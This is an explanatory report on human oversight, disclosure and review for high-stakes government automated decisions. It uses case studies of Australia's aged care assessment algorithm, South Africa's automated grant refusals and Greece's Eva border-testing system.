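# Human oversight and disclosure for high-stakes government decisions made with AI

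## What human oversight means and what makes a decision high-stakes

Government agencies use software to help decide whether a person qualifies for a pension, which travellers to test for a virus, when to warn a town about a flood and which patient gets a scarce hospital bed. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or supplies a score, ranking or recommendation for one. Human oversight means that people monitor the system, judge its results and can step in. Disclosure means that the agency gives information about the system to the person whose case it handled or to the public. Both take staff time, and oversight can slow decisions, so governments that regulate these systems tend to ask for more of both where a mistake would do more harm.

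### Three kinds of system

An automated decision system need not involve AI, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In many systems, programmers turn a law or policy into fixed rules, which the software applies the same way every time. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), gives the example of software that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation.

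A predictive model uses patterns from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one. An agency might use one to score each benefit claim by how likely the claimant is to have misstated their income, then send the highest-scoring claims to an investigator. A generative model produces new content, usually text. A caseworker might use one to summarize forty pages of medical evidence in one page. The New Zealand Law Commission, which is reviewing the law on automated government decisions, also lists agentic systems, which plan and carry out a series of actions with limited supervision.

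When a rules-based system makes an error, the fault is usually in a rule or in the data, and a reviewer can trace it. A faulty rule produces the same error in every case it applies to. Errors in a predictive score are harder to detect, because the score can be right on average and wrong about a particular person. A reviewer of such scores helps mainly by knowing something that the model had no data on.

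To check generated text, a reviewer has to go back to the source material, which may be forty pages long. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that human review fails here because a general-purpose system takes over the analysis, so checking it properly uses up the time and expertise the agency hoped to save. That seems right for summaries and assessments. The argument is weaker where checking is much quicker than writing, as when a caseworker can compare the three figures in a draft letter with the file.

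Some decisions are poorly suited to automation whatever software an agency uses. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in *Automated decision making* (2025), warns that the risk grows as a decision requires more human judgement. Its examples include whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. Two careful officials may disagree about whether a claimant tried hard enough to find work, which makes that question harder to automate than adding up his wages.

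### In, on and over the loop

Writers on the subject usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the chain of steps from input to decision. Suppose a man who works irregular hours claims housing support. One employer paid him late, so his payslips do not match the income he declared. The agency's system compares the two figures and produces a refusal.

With a human in the loop, a person approves or changes each decision before it takes effect. If an AI system proposes refusing a claim, for example, a caseworker may notice a late payment in the file and grant the claim instead. But if she has ninety other files that day, she may approve the refusal without reviewing it closely.

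With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The refusal goes out automatically, and a supervisor watching the day's decisions can stop or reverse it. Whether she does depends on how much this claim stands out from the hundreds around it.

With a human over the loop, people set the system's goals and limits and review its overall results, but nobody looks at the man's claim. Each month, senior officials see how many claims the system refused and how many refusals were overturned on appeal. If people with irregular hours are being refused too often, the officials can change the rule, but by then the man has gone without the money. They could also have decided at the start that the system may grant claims but never refuse them, in which case his file would have gone to a caseworker.

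Being in the loop is easily confused with being on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the decision cannot go ahead, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop, however routine the approval has become. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. For example, if refusals go out after 24 hours unless a caseworker objects, the caseworker is on the loop, even if the procedure looks like approval on an organisation chart, because the refusals still go out when the caseworker is ill.

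Baum and Laux also count setting limits in advance and reviewing results afterwards as being on the loop, though they note that neither can change an individual decision as it happens. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses an EU term, "human-in-command", for people who hold ultimate authority over a system, and keeps "on the loop" for low-risk systems. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues object to the loop metaphor itself. They argue that "human in the loop" now makes systems sound safe while hiding what the person does, much as "greenwashing" hides pollution.

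The objection is fair if an agency offers nothing beyond the phrase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes how each position can fail: people in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions when volumes are high, people on the loop lose vigilance, and people over the loop notice harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the three according to the stakes. For housing support, the system could grant simple claims by itself while a supervisor monitors it, a caseworker could decide every refusal, and senior officials could check the totals.

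A system can also help by flagging the cases it should not decide. The EDPS gives nearly the same example as the housing one: if income records conflict with what a claimant declared, software that checks eligibility for welfare should alert a person and hand over control when necessary. It warns agencies that a system without an explicit mechanism for handing over a case may carry on even when its own uncertainty is high.

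Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome, and does so when the outcome is wrong. Authority includes the power to override the system, which means replacing its result with a different one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is a demanding standard, and an agency cannot meet it by showing that a reviewer was present.

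One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, the caseworker may have the late payslip in front of her and still approve the refusal because the system recommended it. The EDPS reasons that if staff accept results mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, regardless of its official description. It therefore advises agencies to presume that a system is automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

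### The four components of stakes

A high-stakes decision is an official decision or action that can seriously affect someone's rights, health, safety, livelihood or access to essential services. Laws set different thresholds, but the underlying judgement depends on how severe the possible harm is, how hard it would be to reverse, how many people it would affect and how quickly it would occur.

Three of these are standard in human-rights work. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, assesses a harm by its seriousness, scope (the number of people and the time frame) and reversibility (how far effort can restore people to their earlier situation). The assessment depends on who is affected. A month without housing support is a nuisance to someone with savings, but someone without savings may lose their home.

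Speed determines whether anyone can intervene at all. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. Speed also affects reversibility, since some harms become permanent if nobody deals with them promptly, as when rent arrears lead to an eviction.

The four components often point in different directions. The table takes one imagined decision from each of four areas of government.

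| Decision | Severity | Reversibility | Number affected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service access: refusing a disability pension | High for someone without savings | Back-payment restores the money but not a lost home | One person, or thousands if a rule is faulty | Weeks |
| Outbreak measures: ordering a traveller into ten days of quarantine | Moderate for most people | Nobody can give the days back, though the order soon ends | One traveller, and many contacts if an infected person goes free | Hours |
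| Risk communication: issuing a flood warning | Slight for a false alarm, fatal for a missed flood | A correction fixes most false alarms; deaths are final | A whole town | Minutes |
| Resource allocation: assigning the last intensive-care bed | Possibly fatal | None | The few patients who need the bed | Minutes to hours |

In the pension case, a caseworker has time to study the file before any refusal, and the applicant has time to appeal afterwards. An appeal against quarantine is useful only if someone hears it within a day or two. The flood warning affects the most people, but a long approval process could do more damage than a false alarm, so officials have to exercise much of their judgement before the storm, when they set the warning thresholds. The decision about the hospital bed affects very few people, but no appeal can help a patient who has died, which is a reason to have a clinician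 make the decision at the time.

This makes it risky to reduce stakes to an average. A scoring formula that weighted all four components equally could rank the hospital bed below a widespread but trivial error because so few patients are involved. The Council of Europe lets authorities decide how to combine the components, but suggests that they consider both grave effects on a few people and mild effects on many.

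Stakes describe how bad a mistake would be, while risk also includes how likely it is. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses both severity and probability to decide how involved a human should be. In one of its examples, a company's software recommends products to shoppers. IMDA accepts having no human in the loop there, whether poor recommendations are likely or not, because shoppers decide for themselves what to buy and the harm is slight. In a government agency, even a low error rate can produce many mistakes, since a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases will make a thousand mistakes in a million claims.

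### Notice, reasons and review

Long before agencies used software, fair administration required them to tell people about decisions that affected them, explain those decisions and offer a way to challenge them. These duties still apply when software does some of the work.

Notice means telling a person that a decision is coming or has been made, and how it is made. Notice before the decision gives the person a chance to correct the facts. If the agency had written to the man with the late payslip about the mismatch, he could have explained it before anyone refused him.

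According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a proper statement of reasons sets out the decision, the findings of fact and the evidence for them, why the agency preferred this outcome to the alternatives, its legal power to decide, and how to appeal. A printout of the outcome is not enough. The statement can leave out a long calculation as long as the agency keeps a full record of it and supplies it on request.

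Review means someone looks at the decision again and can change it. The agency may assign a different member of staff to do this, and the person affected may then be able to go to an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Recourse is any way to have a decision reviewed and corrected after it is made. Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026), in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, quote the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, adopted by 194 states, under which people should know when AI has informed a decision, have access to the reasons when the decision affects their rights, and be able to make their case to a staff member who can correct it. They also report that in some countries people do not know that a system played any part in their case.

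Recourse is a limited substitute for oversight. It puts the work on the affected person, who may be ill, short of money or unaware that anything went wrong. It also handles one case at a time, while a faulty rule can produce thousands of wrong decisions in a night. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore tells agencies to plan, before switching a system on, how they would find everyone affected by an error and whether they would suspend decisions, remake them or waive debts.

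### Four kinds of transparency

"Transparency" can refer to four practices, which serve different people. An agency can tell a person that it used an automated system. It can explain that person's result. It can list the system in an algorithm register, a public list that describes the automated systems government bodies use. And it can publish the system's source code or its impact assessment, a documented evaluation of how the system could affect people.

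Telling people is the simplest of these, but it often fails. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) cites a survey of 469 people in five European countries that tested ways of telling people they were dealing with an AI. Seventy percent noticed and understood the message when it appeared in a notification banner, compared with 51 percent when a similar notice was part of the surrounding content.

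The value of publishing code depends on who reads it and what kind of system it runs. In September 2020 more than 200 researchers asked Spain's government to be open about its contact-tracing app, Radar Covid, and it released the code within days. Some researchers then questioned whether the code alone made the app transparent. This doubt is stronger for a predictive model, because the code may reveal little about a particular score without the trained model and the person's data. The public will often learn more from an impact assessment in plain language.

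Disclosure can also clash with privacy, intellectual property and security. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena describe a 2019 request in El Salvador for the source code of the health ministry's computer systems. The country's information authority judged that release could expose the state to attack and sealed all 49 systems for seven years. Critics objected that the public would no longer be able to see how hospitals were run. An agency with a real security concern can usually still publish a system's purpose, the data it uses and how to challenge its results.

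None of the four practices replaces the others. The man refused housing support needs an explanation of his own result so that he can point to the late payslip. A register entry would do little for him directly, but it could help a journalist or a legal-aid charity work out why so many people with irregular hours were losing their claims.

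## Access to services: aged care in Australia and emergency grants in South Africa

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2019. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest therefore appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If she had truthfully declared no income while out of work, the system treated her as having under-reported it, and the government sent her a bill. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine (recommendation 17.1). It also recommended a body to monitor and audit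 such decisions (recommendation 17.2).

Both recommendations came up again in a dispute about home care for older people. In November 2025 Australia launched Support at Home, a programme that subsidises nursing, personal care, cleaning and other help for people who want to stay in their own homes. At the same time, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) became mandatory for assessing applicants. The main complaint is that the IAT gives people less help than they need and that the official who meets them cannot correct the result.

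### How the tool sets a funding level

According to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, a trained assessor visits or telephones the older person and gathers detailed information about their health, mobility and circumstances. Assessors work for organisations with government contracts. These contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) in *Aged care single assessment system*. The assessor enters the answers into the assessment tool, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. When the programme began, these ranged from about A$11,000 to about A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category.

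The ANAO describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts supplied scores estimating how much support a person who gave particular answers would need. Experts can disagree about how much support someone needs, even when they use well-developed assessments. The IAT also combines 11 separately validated tools, each with its own error rate, and according to the article, these errors compound.

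If each of the 11 tools were right 95 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57 percent of people. At least one tool would be wrong for the other 43 percent, but fewer people than that would get the wrong funding level, because many of the errors would be too small to change it and some would cancel out. To find the real figure, researchers would have to compare the assigned levels with the services people turned out to need. Open Forum reports that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict services and outcomes.

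An assessor may also notice things that never reach the algorithm. If a woman answers the memory questions well but has burnt pans in her kitchen and unopened bills on the table, an experienced assessor would suspect that she is coping badly. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing where Senator David Pocock asked what the point of assessors was if they could not override the algorithm and their qualitative input did not count. He was told that they were there to run the tool.

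People with motor neurone disease faced a similar problem. The disease causes progressive paralysis, and someone who can wash and dress on the day of the assessment may need help with both a few months later. An assessor who knows the disease can predict this, but a score that depends mainly on what the person can do today won't reflect it. Liao reports that the IAT repeatedly rated people who were deteriorating rapidly as less urgent than they were, and that on June 3, 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. Someone with a rarer, unlisted condition that progresses just as fast still depends on the general rules.

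### The override that assessors never got

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised assessors an override in early guidance but removed it before the tool went live. Officials told the Senate hearing that the decision to remove it dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about eighteen months before the launch. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, however, describes the power as disappearing in November 2025 without consultation or an announcement.

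Department of Health staff were still settling "dot points on override" on October 14, 2025, shortly before the programme began, according to emails in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law. A public petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says that released emails also show the department warning the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no override power.

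The department's public justification is that funding is limited and a standard method distributes it consistently. The timing suggests that cost also mattered. An assessor who can raise a classification can commit tens of thousands of dollars of public money a year, and one who has just visited a frail person at home will more often want to raise it than lower it. Budget officials could reasonably worry about this, but the government had milder options, such as requiring a second signature for any increase.

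HelloCare reports that one of the tool's own designers, the consultant Lynda Henderson, considers the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what her working group intended. According to Pearls and Irritations' *If Support at Home is the answer, what is the problem?* (2026), advisers were told during development that all assessors would be clinicians and all assessments would be face to face. The government included neither condition when it invited bids from assessment agencies.

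This complicates the case for an override. If an assessor without clinical training has spoken to an applicant only by telephone, her disagreement with the algorithm deserves less weight than a geriatric nurse's would after a home visit. But in that case the algorithm also has less reliable answers to work from. An override would help most if the assessor knew more about the applicant than the form records, and the contracts do not guarantee that.

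### The department's defence

The best argument for the IAT is that two people with the same needs should get the same help, no matter which contractor assesses them or how forcefully their children argue. Aged Care Insite (2026) reports Rae as saying that the new system produces "faster, more equitable and fairer outcomes". The health minister, Mark Butler, points out that an earlier royal commission, on aged care, recommended the assessment system.

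However, a system can be consistently wrong. Open Forum warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. Two people with early dementia would then receive the same amount, and it would be too little for both. A common assessment system also does not require the software's result to be final. Assessors could all use the same tool and override its result in the few cases where they could justify it.

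The government also stresses the role of people, and Rae describes the tool as one part of a process that qualified assessors carry out. Egan's *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked him in Parliament in February 2026 whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Rae maintained that the algorithm does not replace assessors, but workers rejected this claim in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026).

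When results have looked wrong, the department has attributed them to what the assessors entered. Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department will sometimes be right, since ticking the wrong box can cause a wrong classification, and correcting the entry will fix it. But entry errors cannot explain a case in which the assessor recorded everything accurately and still thinks the level is wrong, which is when she would need an override.

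A third defence of the IAT is that it follows rules and is not AI. "An algorithm is just a process," Rae said on ABC Radio National, without directly answering whether a person could override it. The defence is accurate about the software, and the distinction matters for regulation because Canada's rules on automated decisions cover fixed-rule software, while the American ones apply only to AI. It matters less to an older person whose funding is too low. Fixed rules are also easier to publish and check than a machine-learning model, so this defence makes it harder to justify keeping them from the public.

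The department published information about the classification algorithm on October 6, 2026, eleven months after the tool became mandatory. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment result.

The two sides also disagree about testing. Liao reports that a Senate session for questioning officials about spending revealed that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. The department has since cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. These claims can both be true, because a trial of the questions can show whether they are clear and how long they take without showing whether the resulting level is right. The Ombudsman noted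 that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

### What the review figures show

An older person who disagrees with a classification can ask the department to review it. Officials told the Senate that 989 people had done so in the five months after November 1, 2025, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition MP David Batt. There were 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the previous system.

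Rough comparisons suggest that growth in the number of assessments explains little of the increase in requests. Aged Care Insite reports Rae's figure of around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, or a little over 40,000 a month. At that rate, 989 requests in five months is roughly one for every 210 assessments. In 2024–25, the department counted more than 200,000 assessments, so 170 requests was fewer than one for every 1,100. Publicity may explain more of the increase, since people are more likely to challenge a decision after hearing that other decisions were wrong.

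By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. Liao gives the outcomes for 541 of them, which leaves 65 unexplained.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed: the original decision stood | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The reviewer changed the decision in 132 of the 224 cases where it was either affirmed or changed, or 59 percent. People ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, so their cases are much more likely than average to contain an error, and the 59 percent figure can't be taken as the error rate for all classifications.

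Dividing the 132 changed decisions by the number of assessments would be just as misleading, because the very low error rate it produces would leave out errors that nobody challenged. Some people do not know that they can ask for a review. Others are too ill or tired, or accept a low level because they would rather have some help than fight for more. Almost nobody challenges a level that is too high, so the figures are of very little use for estimating errors in the applicant's favour. The 215 withdrawals could include people who gave up, died or obtained a new assessment instead.

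A review may also miss errors in the algorithm's rules. Correcting a mistaken answer and rerunning the same algorithm will improve the result only if the answer was the problem. To estimate the overall error rate, the department would need to randomly sample all assessments, including undisputed ones, and have experienced clinicians judge each person's needs without seeing the algorithm's result. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often people received a wrong one.

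A successful review can still come too late to help. The ANAO found that in October 2025, before the tool became mandatory, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. The petition cites an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners*, which found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already agreed they needed. The IAT was not yet mandatory, so it did not cause those deaths, but they show how little time some applicants have. The petition also describes its author's partner, who has a brain tumour and moved from the third of four levels under the old system to the third of eight under the new one. The couple expect to give up the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking, and a later increase in funding might not restore that ability.

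### Attempts to put a person back in charge

In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation into Australia's automated aged care assessments. The country's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), which called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

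The government's first general response, in June, was to let assessors reopen a completed assessment in complex cases where the funding did not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the information entered into the system, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, a national advocacy body, called this "a sensible approach" and asked for clearer appeal routes and more attention to how a person's circumstances change over time. In The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, an expert said that the editing function creates inefficiencies and avoids deeper questions about the tool.

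Reopening works well for correcting a missing or mistaken answer, but it works poorly when the rule is faulty and could then do harm. If an assessor believes that a man needs level 5 but accurate answers keep producing level 3, the assessor can help him only by describing him as more disabled than he is. The department would then have a false record of his condition and no record that its rule had failed. With an open override, the assessor could leave the answers unchanged and record why the result was wrong.

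Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill in the Senate that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when their clinical judgement contradicts it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the agency used the tool, and give anyone assessed since November 1, 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got their case wrong. According to the petition, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human decisions and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

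The Ombudsman's main finding, reported on October 26, was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Under current law, assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and without more transparency it was a "technological black box". The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the two recommendations that followed Robodebt, one on review, explanation and published rules, and the other on independent audit.

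The proposed remedy was a law that would let "assessment delegates", the officials who formally make the decisions, substitute a different decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this proposal and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the report in the first half of that year.

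A month later, a Senate committee reached a similar conclusion in an interim report. It recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays and pushes people into hospitals and residential homes too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The article sensibly cautions that an override does not repair the underlying scoring.

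If the rules underestimate dementia, for instance, an override requires thousands of assessors to each notice the fault and correct it by hand, and some will not. Changing the rule would help everyone at once, but the independent review will not report until 2027, and people who need care now cannot wait for it. It makes sense to introduce the override first and use the reasons assessors record to decide which rules to change.

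The proposals also differ on who could change the result. The committee would give that power to clinicians, Ruston's bill would give it to qualified assessors, and the Ombudsman would give it to the delegates. A delegate who works only from the file would not have met the person, so they would need the assessor's written observations. The January route is narrower than any of these. "Exceptional circumstances" suits a rare disease, but it would exclude a common condition that the rules consistently undervalue.

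The Attorney-General is also leading the government's work on rules for automated decisions in general, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A general law could settle in advance who may override a system, so people would not need to campaign over each programme separately.

The next programme may be disability support. A 2026 bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, largely kept cuts that the government had forecast would save A$37.8 billion over four years. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that in mid-August the bill was close to passing the Senate with support from the opposition Coalition. *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (Weisenberger, 2026) argued that the changes would put an algorithm in control of care and take people out of the process.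 As in aged care, the government is trying to restrain spending and standardise decisions at the same time. This makes independent testing more important, because a rule that sets support too low also saves money, which gives the department that funds the support less reason to look for the error.

### A grant that software can refuse by itself

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant involves no assessor. The government created it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for working-age adults with little or no income. It paid R350 a month at first and R370 from April 2024, roughly US$20. To qualify, a person must have no more than R624 a month, the official 2021 estimate of what one person needed to spend on food alone.

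People had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency then compared each applicant's identity number with government databases, including records of unemployment insurance, public-sector pay and student aid. It also asked the banks whether the money entering the applicant's account that month exceeded the limit of R624. A database match or deposits above the limit could lead to a refusal without any official looking at the case. The agency repeated the checks every month, so someone who qualified in March could lose the grant in April.

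Suppose an unemployed mother receives R700 from her brother to buy a school uniform. The deposit is over the limit, so the system treats her as having enough to live on, even though the money went on the uniform and there will be no more next month. A clerk could find this out with one question, but the process has no step where anyone would ask it. Databases cause a different kind of error. A man who lost his job in January may still appear to have one in March if his employer has not updated its records.

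An appeal should have caught such mistakes. An independent tribunal could reverse a refusal, but it could consider only the information that the agency already had, and applicants could not submit new evidence. The mother could not produce a letter from her brother, and the man could not show his dismissal notice.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria, which ruled in their favour in January 2025. South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance and requires the state to take reasonable steps, within its available resources, to fulfil that right over time. The court applied this standard to each stage of the process.

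The court rejected online-only applications because they shut out people without a smartphone, mobile data or the skill to complete the form, who are often among the poorest. It also objected to the checks, because the regulations defined income so broadly that occasional gifts and loans counted as regular earnings, and because the databases could be wrong or out of date. Applicants could not correct these mistakes on appeal because they were barred from submitting new evidence. The court criticised the government for letting inflation erode the grant and the income limit, and ordered it to plan increases.

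This reasoning does not make automated checks unlawful in themselves. The government had practical reasons to use them. It had a limited budget and millions of applications to process each month, and it had set up the grant in an emergency, when offices were closed. Reviewing every refusal by hand would be expensive. At five minutes each, a million refusals a month would take about 520 full-time staff to review, and five minutes would rarely be long enough to establish where a deposit came from.

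The agency could make cheaper changes in response to the court's objections. It could accept paper applications at its offices, stop treating a single deposit as proof of income, and let people send evidence when they dispute a result. Staff would then spend their time on contested refusals and applicants who cannot use the website. The government appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on August 25, 2026. Under South African law, an appeal ordinarily suspends the order, so the ruling did not by itself change how the agency treated applicants.

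### No power to override and no official to ask

The Australian assessor must complete the assessment before there can be a classification, but she cannot change the result, so she provides none of the protection that people usually expect from human involvement. She may have met the applicant, understood the illness and noticed the error, but she lacks the authority to correct it. Parliament could give her that authority by changing the law.

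The South African applicant has a more basic problem, because nobody in the process knows anything about her beyond what the databases and the bank supplied. An official with the power to override the decision would help little if that official saw only the same records, as the appeal tribunal did. The agency would first need a way to receive the missing facts, at a counter, by telephone or through documents on appeal.

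The South African errors are also harder for the government to discover. In Australia, assessors see both the person and the tool's result, so they can report that the tool keeps underrating a particular condition. When software refuses a grant by itself, the agency learns of an error only if the applicant complains, and someone who cannot afford mobile data may be unable to complain. An agency that automates refusals therefore needs to contact a random sample of the people it has refused and check whether the records were right.

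The R370 grant is trivial to most taxpayers, but the stakes are high for someone living on less than R624 a month, because the grant pays for much of their food.

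## Outbreak measures: border testing in Greece and quarantine orders in Israel

Governments have a stronger case for letting software act at once in an outbreak than in a home care application, which can usually wait a few days while someone checks it, because each infected person who goes unnoticed may infect others in the meantime. Greece and Israel both did so during the Covid-19 pandemic. In summer 2020 Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test. From March 2020 Israel used its domestic security service's phone-tracking database to find people who had been near a patient, and ordered them into quarantine by text message. Both systems were often wrong about individuals. In Greece this usually meant that a healthy traveller was swabbed, while in Israel it could mean up to two weeks of confinement.

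### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece wanted to reopen to tourists but could not test them all. Regulators had not yet approved rapid tests, and new laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to arrive. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain how they worked with the Greek government to build Eva, a system for making the best use of the available tests. They published their estimates of its results in *Nature* in 2021. Eva ran from August 6 to October 30, 2020. In the peak months of August and September, it assigned about 5,400 tests a day across 40 ports of entry, enough for roughly one arrival in six.

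Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving, giving its country and region of origin, age groups, genders, point of entry and destination. Eva used the forms to sort travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Using every combination of region, age and gender would have produced more than 500,000 types, most with almost no travellers, so Eva split a country only when recent results from some group differed clearly from the rest. If Madrid stood out, for example, "Spain" became "Madrid" and "Spain except Madrid". Over the summer, this procedure separated out a handful of regions but no age groups or genders.

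Next, Eva estimated the prevalence of each type, the share of its travellers who were infected. This was difficult because only about 2 travellers in 1,000 carried the virus, some countries sent few visitors, and results more than two weeks old were of little use. The obvious estimate, the share of recent tests that were positive, was so erratic for small countries that, averaged across countries, it was less accurate than assuming nobody was infected.

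Eva instead used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each type's figure towards the average for all types:

estimate = (S × average rate + positives) ÷ (S + tests)

S is the weight given to the average, expressed as a number of tests, and Eva calculated it from the data. A type's estimate is close to the average when the type has very few tests, and close to the type's own results once it has thousands.

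### A worked example

Suppose the average rate is 0.2 percent and S is 500. Country A sends many visitors and Country B sends few. The counts below are invented. Under this model, the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being within the range in the last row.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the past two weeks | 2,000 | 50 |
| Positive results | 12 | 1 |
| Share positive | 0.60% | 2.00% |
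| Estimate | 13 ÷ 2,500 = 0.52% | 2 ÷ 550 = 0.36% |
| Plausible range | 0.28% to 0.84% | 0.04% to 1.01% |

On the raw figures, B looks more than three times as risky as A. After the adjustment, A looks riskier, because B's one positive in 50 could easily be chance. But B's range is wide, and its true rate could still be higher than A's.

Tomorrow 400 travellers will arrive from A and 100 from B, and Greece has 300 tests for them. Giving all 300 to A would catch the most infections that day, about 1.56 on average. But Greece would learn nothing more about B, and within two weeks it would have no recent results from there. Giving 40 of the tests to B lowers the average to about 1.50, or one more missed infection every 16 days.

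Eva could soon make up for that loss. If B's true rate is 1 percent, 40 tests a day for five days would find about two more cases. B's estimate would rise to 4 ÷ 750, or 0.53 percent, just above A's, and Eva would begin to prioritise travellers from B. Eva ranked types by a score that combined estimated prevalence with the value of the information from another test. Some of the designers' partners in Greece initially thought the exploratory tests were wasteful. Charts of the plausible ranges of prevalence helped explain why a type that looked safe might still need testing.

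Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and Eva had to set each day's tests in the morning because remote ports lacked reliable internet. A simpler system would keep testing B heavily until the first results came back. Eva avoided this by provisionally counting each assigned test as if its expected result had already arrived. Assigning 40 tests to B would add 40 tests and about 0.15 of a positive to its record. B's estimate would stay at 0.36 percent, but its range would narrow, so further tests of B would have lower priority.

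The designers compared Eva with and without the correction, using real data from September 1, 2020. Without it, Eva would have tested more than half the travellers from a place with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30 percent of those from a place with 2.89 per 1,000. The corrected version tested nearly everyone from the riskier place and very few from the safer one.

### How much Eva improved on simpler methods

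Greece had planned to test arrivals at random. Bastani and colleagues estimate that in August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. After the peak season the figure fell to 1.36. Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* reports two to four times as many during peak travel, but the designers' average for the two months is safer to rely on.

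Comparing Eva with policies based on country-level statistics is more informative. Greece could have tested travellers in proportion to the cases per person, deaths per person or share of positive tests in their home countries. Those policies would have needed the same forms and much the same technology, so any advantage Eva had over them came from learning from results at the border. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as those policies would have found in the peak season, and about 1.1 times as many afterwards.

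All these figures are estimates. Greece did not run the other policies alongside Eva, so the researchers had to infer the number of infections among untested travellers from the results of those who were tested. The people who evaluated Eva had also designed it. The number of infections found at the border is only a rough measure of how much illness Greece avoided.

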